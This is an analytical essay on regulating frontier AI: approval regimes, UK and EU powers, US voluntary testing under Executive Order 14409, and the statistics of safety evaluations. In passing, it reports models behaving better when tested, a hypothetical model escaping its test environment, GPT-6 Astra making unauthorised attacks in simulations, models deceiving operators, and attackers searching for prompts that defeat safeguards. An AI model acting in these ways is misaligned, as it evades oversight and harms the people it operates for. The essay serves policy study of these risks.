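The FDA's ability to get studies from companies seems to depend heavily on its power to withhold approval. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still require further studies or take the drug off the market, but the company already has the approval it most wanted. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

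### Why frontier AI fits the drug model badly

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless think that a simple copy of the FDA would work poorly for frontier AI. A drug regulator evaluates a molecule, which is the same whoever sells it. A developer or customer can train an AI model further or connect it to software that gives it new tools, and either change may alter the risk. The regulator would have to decide when the modified system counts as a new product.

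An AI regulator would also have trouble pooling evidence. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but a thousand incident reports about an AI model might concern dozens of altered versions.

A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but someone could still steal an AI model that fails, and its developer can keep using it internally. A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover these risks, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator should have to approve large training runs, or the data centres that host them, before release is considered. MIRI objects to a similar gap in S. 2938.

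Perhaps their most serious objection is that the possible harms are poorly understood. Drug regulators know that a new compound may damage the liver, have statistics on how often this happens, and know what it does to a patient. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. For example, people can foresee a terrorist using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, but cannot say how likely that is. Some harms from AI may not even be on anyone's list. Red-teaming does little to find those, because testers mostly try attacks they have imagined. The stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn in training to behave better when tested than when in use.

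Whether it is reasonable to require proof of safety depends heavily on whether anyone can supply it. In the invented example, the veto produced evidence because the company could pay for a trial and had a good chance of passing it. If no known experiment could bring the estimated risk below the regulator's limit, the same veto would produce no evidence. It would either act as a ban or put the regulator under pressure to accept whatever tests existed.

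Risks from AI can also spread more widely than risks from drugs. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a model that writes self-spreading malware could harm people who have never used it, in countries whose governments had no say in its release. Developers might also move to countries with lighter rules. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need to align their rules on AI far more closely than their rules on drugs.

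The FDA also has help from doctors, who decide who gets a drug; insurers, who generally pay only for recognised treatments; and patients, who can sue. American government agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, while Britain's AI Security Institute has about a hundred technical staff. An AI model, meanwhile, may pass from its developer to another company that builds a product on it, then to that company's customers. The company building the product may decide how to monitor users and which safeguards to add, but it often lacks the expertise and inside information to test the model properly.

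Many present harms arise at that later stage. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes prison systems that profile inmates in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. The committee, made up of British MPs and peers, complains that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Licensing the underlying model would do little to stop a prison from using it badly.

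### Replies to the objections

Carpenter and Ezell do not take this as proof that approval regulation is impossible. The American government gained the power to keep most drugs off the market only gradually. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let it inspect products and remove them from sale, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials developed over the same years. AI regulators could learn in a similar way from registration and incident reporting, so the duties that Casper and colleagues propose could also help prepare for a stricter regime.

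They also cite history in response to the fear that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. Europe long set lower standards for drugs than the United States did, but it later raised them, and many observers now consider its rules the stricter of the two.

But the FDA took more than half a century to move from inspection to requiring proof of effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning by experience is risky if the worst harms create conditions that are hard to escape. This supports requiring proof first, because a regulator that can learn from a few thousand cases of liver damage may not get a second try after an engineered pandemic.

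Some of the practical objections have partial answers. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so a regulator could use the companies that own the data centres to look for large training runs. High costs may also keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Both answers weaken if cheaper methods let small organisations build or greatly improve these models.

A regulator could also ask for evidence only on a few named dangers. This approach would miss harms nobody had thought of, but it would avoid demanding proof that a general-purpose system is safe in every use, which no developer could give.

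The argument for acting before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. Evidence found after release comes too late to stop people from getting them.

"Proof of safety" can only mean evidence that the risk is below some stated level, because a regulator that required certainty that no disaster could happen would approve nothing. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the harshest rule merely because somebody can imagine the end of the world. Choosing the level of acceptable risk is a political decision as much as a scientific one.

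### The Commons committee's ten gaps

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up that decision in the autumn of 2026. They began their inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day. The resulting report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

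Four of the gaps would, if Parliament filled them, give Britain most of what an approval regime needs:

- Britain has no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for the decision.
- The state has no statutory power to obtain a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but warn that its access to unreleased models has been under threat.
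- Developers have no duty to produce evidence of safety before release.
- Nobody has the power to restrict or halt a release.

These powers depend on one another. With access but no threshold, the government could test a model, but nobody would have to act on the results. A power to halt would be hard to use well without access, because ministers would be relying on the developer's own account of its model. The committee similarly points out that the present voluntary system does not guarantee action when the company and the public authorities disagree about whether a model is safe.

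Together, the powers would amount to approval regulation only if the developer had to wait for an answer before releasing a model. If the state can only halt a release, a model goes out unless somebody objects, and an overworked regulator will let some through. Under approval regulation, an overworked regulator would delay every model, including those that could have done a lot of good.

Several of the other gaps match points researchers have already raised. The committee wants controls on training and internal use, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It also finds that Britain lacks mandatory incident reporting and good protection for whistleblowers, both goals of Casper and colleagues. The last two gaps concern independent verification of companies' safety claims, and liability and redress for people harmed by AI.

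The MPs present stricter rules as good for the economy. They cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth, and argue that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. Stricter rules would speed adoption in this way only if distrust were a major obstacle, as opposed to cost or a shortage of skills.

The committee also recognises a limit on what Britain can do alone. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. A British veto could keep a product off sale in Britain, but it could not stop a release elsewhere or easily stop people downloading the weights. The MPs therefore want an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic law. They would combine targeted regulation with a statutory duty on developers to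 prevent harm, a set of digital rights, and criminal penalties for people who misuse models.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected compulsory independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), but ministers are interested in some of the other powers. In the exchange that Byrne published, Andy Burnham said that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, and might work inside the companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government has also proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. That could supply much of the access the committee wants, but a power to inspect would not by itself oblige developers to show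 that their models are safe.

### Blocking and withdrawing models

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that government should be able to block models. This makes it harder to argue that no developer could operate under such a power, although a company that already spends heavily on testing would lose less from the rule than a rival that does not. Burnham told the MPs that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

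The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already includes a power to remove models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties date from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model if the documents do not show whether the developer has complied. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through its programming interface or access to its source code. A company that refuses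 access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

After that, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a stronger power than any in S. 2938, but the developer does not need the Commission's permission to put the model on the market. Before the Commission can order measures to reduce a systemic risk, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so the Commission still has to argue that the model is dangerous. The order may also come too late for an open-weight model, because people may already have downloaded copies.

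## The case for voluntary testing

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to let it test a model. The British and American governments mostly ask for access instead. Supporters of voluntary testing think it produces more information than compulsion would and causes less delay for the people who need new models for defence. They also fear that a country that compels developers may lose access to their models.

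### What agreement might achieve

A company knows things about its model that outside testers would take weeks to find, if they found them at all. Suppose an engineer has noticed that a new model sometimes breaks out of its test environment during very long tasks. If the government's testers can help fix the fault but can't delay the release, the company can tell them about it on the first day. If reporting the fault could delay a release worth $1 billion, the company's lawyers would probably rather not mention it unless asked. Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that if companies share data on vulnerabilities with the American government, someone may later subpoena it.

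There is only circumstantial evidence that companies cooperate more with voluntary schemes than with mandatory ones. OpenAI let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test GPT-6 Astra before release with its cyber filters off, though no law required it to. In May 2026 a British minister said, in remarks published by Westminster Brief, that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. But those companies do not tell AISI how they train the models, which is the sort of information S. 2938 would make them hand over.

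The candour argument is also stronger against some laws than others. Under approval regulation, a company has a strong reason to hide a bad result. S. 2938 has no pass mark, and Congress could bar the use of test results in court. Ropes & Gray points out that a 2015 law may already protect some of the cybersecurity information that companies volunteer. With protections like these, compulsory testing might reduce candour only a little, though a company might still be less open for fear that its results could lead to new laws.

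Another concern is that testing delays a model's release. A model that finds holes in software also helps people fix them, so a hospital's security staff go without that help while a government reviews the model. Attackers have to wait for that model too, but they may have another one from a developer that skipped the review. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accept that a company that takes part in a review will release its model later than one that does not. They still favour voluntary review because they consider the cyber threat serious enough to justify the delay.

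Rules fixed in law can also become outdated. The compute threshold in S. 2938, for example, would be slow to change. Officials and companies working by agreement can change a test as soon as a new ability appears. They can also abandon it just as quickly, so Frazier and Rozenshtein think stability will have to come from Congress.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up the main American scheme on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of the order concerns the government's own computers. It also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

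Section 3, which deals with new models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can use the model early to secure their systems. The order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections but leaves the details to the framework.

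The order's 30-day period ends when the model goes to the trusted partners, though news reports often described it as a period before public release. The order sets no deadline for public release. Any delay therefore first affects defenders outside the government.

Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A model could do alarmingly well on the NSA's benchmark without any legal consequence under the order. The designation only gives the developer an opportunity to cooperate.

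Secrecy makes the designation hard to predict. Ropes & Gray observes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can on a federal standard. Foreign companies may also hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

### How 90 days became 30

The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model's apparent ability to find software vulnerabilities, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The administration then floated the idea of compulsory federal review but had distanced itself from the idea by mid-May, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could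 land as soon as Thursday*. It also made separate agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluate their models before release, as Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full a draft of the order, which allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American developers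 and give China the lead.

SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a report that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed the draft and OpenAI supported it. Some of Trump's allies wanted to go much further than the draft. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing compulsory.

Trump signed the revised order 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits senior aides with persuading him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, and reports few substantive changes apart from a shorter window. The draft already contained the clause against licensing, so shortening the window from 90 days to 30 was the main concession to its critics.

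Cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 would leave a testing team of fixed size with about the same number of working hours for each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, the team would have about six models under review at any time with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews. The longer period would give the team more days with each model, but it would have to divide those days among more models.

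The longer window would mainly help with slow methods. Under the timetable AISI described in 2024, the quicker tests fit into 30 days, but an uplift trial run after them might not.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished its AI framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials the next day and agreed to it. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it on 10 September.

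The public knows about the framework only through leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gathers the reported terms. The framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, though her source said neither phrase was clearly defined. Companies should submit models nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review them.

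During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company may have to limit its own employees' use of it. S. 2938, the compulsory scheme, lets companies use their untested models internally, so the voluntary scheme may be stricter on this point.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan reports that some people expect this to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they will face fewer obstacles. Others expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

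People with very different views of regulation object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears excessive regulation, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the job and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill to arrange that.

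### The White House accord

The order and its framework concern what a model can do before release. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a second agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, about how the companies supervise themselves. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, is not among them.

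Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe the accord's terms in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company promises "robust internal controls" and an independent external auditor to assess whether they work. A board committee then evaluates the internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text also allows that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

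The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same day, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

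An audit of a company's controls covers some things that a test before release would miss, such as whether the company monitors a model properly afterwards. But it adds no government testing, and the auditor reports to the company's own directors. Officials deciding whether to write a law would learn from the reports only what the company or the auditor chose to pass on, unless the parties agree otherwise.

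Musk and Zuckerberg both signed, four months after reportedly opposing the draft order. Supporters of voluntary schemes could fairly say that negotiation brought in people who would have opposed a bill. A sceptic could reply that the two men signed because the accord required so little of them.

### Why Britain has not made testing compulsory

In Britain, the argument is mostly about access to the most advanced models. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 why he rejected a law requiring independent testing. He said that American companies develop the most advanced models first and Chinese companies follow later. It "would be counterproductive", he said, if Britain took a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also argued that no country could solve the problem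 by passing its own law.

Britain relies on existing regulators, each of which oversees AI in its own field. The previous government planned to supplement them with a bill on the dangers of frontier AI to public safety, but it never became law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which describes the government as drafting the bill, warns that many of the existing regulators lack money, powers and technical expertise.

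Its successor has shown little enthusiasm for reviving the plan. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he argued copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer she interviewed thought this overstated, because copyright holders usually have to sue. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training models in Britain would not affect the models trained abroad that British companies and hospitals use.

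Reynolds's argument is stronger, but it depends on how developers would react. A company would give up its British revenue to avoid a test only if the test were very slow or expensive, or if it feared that other countries would copy the law. The European Union is a partial comparison, because the Commission gained its powers to evaluate models in August 2026. If developers keep releasing their best models there without much delay, Britain has less reason to fear losing access, though the EU is a much larger market and so harder to abandon. The government's own proposal for a power to inspect foreign AI companies is also hard to reconcile with his position, because a developer could object to an inspection as easily as to a test.

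Britain can also lose access without passing any law. At a hearing in July, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks (*Oral evidence*, 2026). This supports Reynolds's view that Britain is in a weak position, but it also means that keeping testing voluntary does not secure the access he wants to protect.

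### Can a company simply refuse?

An obvious objection to a voluntary scheme is that developers can stay out or leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the American order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Companies with something to hide have more reason to decline, so the models that most need testing may go untested.

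Companies agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let governments test new models, but Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the British institute, AISI, had been unable to get access to some of them. In response, a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to Wired-Gov. The minister's account of AISI's work in 2026 suggests that cooperation has improved since, although the phrase "engaged with" in that account could mean less than a full test.

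Defenders reply that refusing has consequences even without a law. Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations, particularly if rivals take part. A government can also offer things companies want, such as technical help or a say in who gets early access.

Pressure can go well beyond that. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official said that the government did not approve releases. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

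Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried in June that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the scheme against companies it was in conflict with. His example was Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

This is a problem for the argument from candour. If companies can refuse testing without repercussions, the scheme will have gaps. If they can't, they have much the same reason to hide bad results as they would under a law, but with fewer protections, because a statute would tell them what the government may do with the results.

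Frazier and Rozenshtein answer that governments will seek access to powerful models whatever the rules are. Without an agreed process, they argue, governments will get that access through private calls, on terms that change from case to case, and will probably pass a hasty and excessive law after a serious attack. This is a good argument for settled rules, but an unpublished framework provides only part of what Frazier and Rozenshtein asked for, because outsiders cannot check whether officials treat two companies alike, or even whether a company has submitted its model.

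### What a cyber benchmark misses

The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability. A model that is mediocre at hacking could still give a novice useful help with a dangerous biological virus, or deceive the people who run it. Under the order, neither ability would make it a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a broader shift away from making AI systems behave as people intend and towards protecting against threats such as cyberattacks.

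The White House defended the narrow scope when Trump signed the order, saying that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". After Mythos, the government also had better evidence about hacking than about any other danger, and the NSA has expertise in it that a civilian agency would struggle to match. A programme that tried to measure every danger in 30 days might measure none of them well.

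Other arrangements fill part of the gap. The Commerce Department's centre tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, and the accord's internal controls could cover deception. The August framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which might include biological weapons. But each of these arrangements depends on a company's consent, and officials could drop the tests for a neglected danger without telling the public.

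Expertise is a weaker reason for leaving out open-weight models, because the same cyber benchmark would work on them. Nolan notes that Washington worries most about open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those companies have little reason to give the NSA early access, but a US law requiring it would also be hard to enforce against them. Either way, the government can test their models only after the weights are public, which is too late to give defenders a head start.

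## What a test can show about real risk

A high score on the NSA's benchmark shows that a model can hack, but not whether it would attack a system without being told to, or how much damage a criminal would do with it. Officials who want to base regulation on evidence need to know all three, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

### Ability, behaviour and harm

The simplest claim a test can support is that a model can do something dangerous, and one fair success proves it. A model that takes over a simulated network once in ten attempts has the ability, and an attacker can run it ten times. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have written poor prompts or stopped too early.

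Claims about behaviour concern what a model will do and how often. Capture-the-flag exercises provide almost no evidence on this, because the testers tell the model to break in and it obeys. Testers have to put the model in situations like those it will meet in use, give it a chance to misbehave, and count how often it does. The AI Security Institute ran simulations of this kind with GPT-6 Astra, and the model carried out attacks that nobody had authorised. One bad act in a simulation shows that the behaviour is possible, but a legislator will also want to know whether it happens once in ten tasks or once in ten million.

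Harm depends on much more than the model. Suppose an AI system raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous project from 5 to 10 per cent. About 50 more people succeed if 1,000 try, but there is no extra harm if nobody does. An uplift trial can estimate the five-point difference, but only police and intelligence agencies have a good idea of how many people would try. The damage also depends on whether anyone stops them and how well hospitals cope.

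A model's abilities can be dangerous even when its behaviour is not, and vice versa. A very capable model might never misuse its abilities unprompted but still be dangerous if stolen. A much less capable model might delete a company's records by mistake. Ability matters more than behaviour for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the good behaviour with further training.

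### When a model scores too low

Weak elicitation mostly distorts claims about ability, because the score is only a lower limit on what the system can do, and readers may easily mistake it for an upper limit.

A test's result depends heavily on how much text the model is allowed to process. The AI Security Institute (AISI) let Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model of April 2026, process up to 100 million tokens (short chunks of text) in each attempt on a simulated network. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The result therefore applies to an attacker with about that token budget, and an attacker with a larger one might get further with the same model.

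Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test, so good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a clean run proves

Even if a model completes 3,000 test tasks without doing what testers are worried about, the danger may not be negligible. Testers can use a simple calculation to see how much risk could remain.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each task, its chance of completing *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set aside values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the borderline value is about 3/*n*.

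After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A rate just under that would still mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
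| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate might be zero. A minister who announced that the model fails 1,000 times in a million would misread the result as badly as one who announced that it never fails.

The ceiling rises quickly once failures appear. In the earlier example, a model deceived its operators in 2 of 1,000 simulated tasks, so the best estimate for a million tasks a day was 2,000 deceptions. The same sort of calculation puts the 95 per cent ceiling at about 6,300 a day.

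All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers wrote only 30 prompts and ran each one 100 times, so that they could report 3,000 trials. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the repeats add no information. The sample is then really 30, and the ceiling is about 10 per cent. Even minor changes to a prompt's format can alter the result. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which such changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

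### Why hostile users break the rule

An attacker does not pick prompts at random. If a safeguard fails on one prompt in a million, random testing will probably miss the fault, but an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it with a success rate close to 100 per cent and post it online for others.

Even an attacker with no skill can keep trying. If a safeguard fails at random on 0.1 per cent of attempts, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A program can send that many prompts quickly, as in AISI's anthrax test.

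It makes more sense to measure safeguards by how much work an attack takes. An official could compare the six hours that AISI's red team spent on OpenAI's chatbot with the time it spent on the previous model. This is still a rough guide, because a more skilful team might have needed only one hour, and finding nothing in six hours would not have ruled out a success in sixty.

### A certificate with a number on it

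Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to certify AI systems against a stated failure rate. They complain that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require systems to be acceptably safe but don't define "acceptable" with a number.

Levy and Perl would split certification into two stages. A public authority would first set the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of conditions in which that limit applies, such as glare or scratches on a car's camera. They do not think engineers should make this choice, which they compare to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in return for mobility.

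Testers would then estimate the system's failure rate by sampling. For a camera that detects pedestrians, they would take a picture the system classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies. For each copy, they would record the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rated most likely. If the scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, the testers can calculate from its shape how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. They would repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

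This method uses a bell curve to estimate rare failures without an enormous number of trials, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether the curve fits. Levy and Perl report that it often doesn't fit for language models when the altered inputs contain typing errors. In one check the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That is very accurate for a system that fails 6 per cent of the time, but 0.17 percentage points is 1,700 failures in a million, far above any limit people would want for a catastrophic error.

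The margin for sampling error is also a problem. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic braking system held to aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for almost any data but is very conservative, as they acknowledge. A developer would need about 2.3 billion billion pictures to bring the margin down to one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence. At a million pictures a second, that would take more than 70,000 years. Simply counting failures would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The braking example is a proof of concept, and nobody has yet certified a real braking system this way.

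The method also excludes malicious attacks by design. It treats failures as accidents, as aviation software standards do, so a certificate would cover a camera dazzled by the sun but not a person trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. It is therefore poorly suited to many of the dangers that led governments to test frontier models. The first stage would still be useful because, whatever method testers used, an authority could publish the kind of risk threshold that British MPs want.

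### Can AI change people's political opinions?

AISI's persuasion research shows how much a large experiment can establish about an ability. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments with tens of thousands of British adults, covering 19 language models, 707 political issues and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

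Each participant rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group who had no such conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points on average. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a short message written by AI. When the researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

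The study also found that giving the models personal information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, although many people worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. Telling a model to use facts and evidence had a much larger effect. The conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

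Perhaps the most useful finding for legislators is that a model does not need to be large to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion. But a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from an effect of about 6 points to about 9 when they had a second model pick its most persuasive reply at each turn. That put it level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with less than a hundredth of the compute that would bring it under S. 2938. A law that covers only the largest training runs would therefore miss some very persuasive systems.

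A policymaker could conclude from this that current models can change what people say they think, and that some of the change lasts for at least a month. The study does not show that AI could swing an election by 12 points. It did not measure votes, and participants talked for only nine minutes on average as part of a paid survey. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life. The study also does not show whether models try to persuade people unprompted, because the researchers told them to.

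### How dangerous was Claude Mythos?

It is often hard to tell how closely the target in a test of hacking ability resembles a real one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on a cyber range called The Last Ones, where taking over the whole network requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

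Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can solve the range, but they give only a rough idea of how reliably. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same range, but the difference could easily be luck. The newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before, so this is better evidence of progress.

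The ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often have. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if somebody gave it network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These findings were enough to justify telling businesses to install their security updates, but not to tell a bank that the model would breach its monitored network.

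Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled AISI's results with other public evidence in June. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measured how well a model exploits a software weakness it already knows about.

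It was harder to judge whether Mythos was also much better at finding weaknesses. Reports of serious software flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

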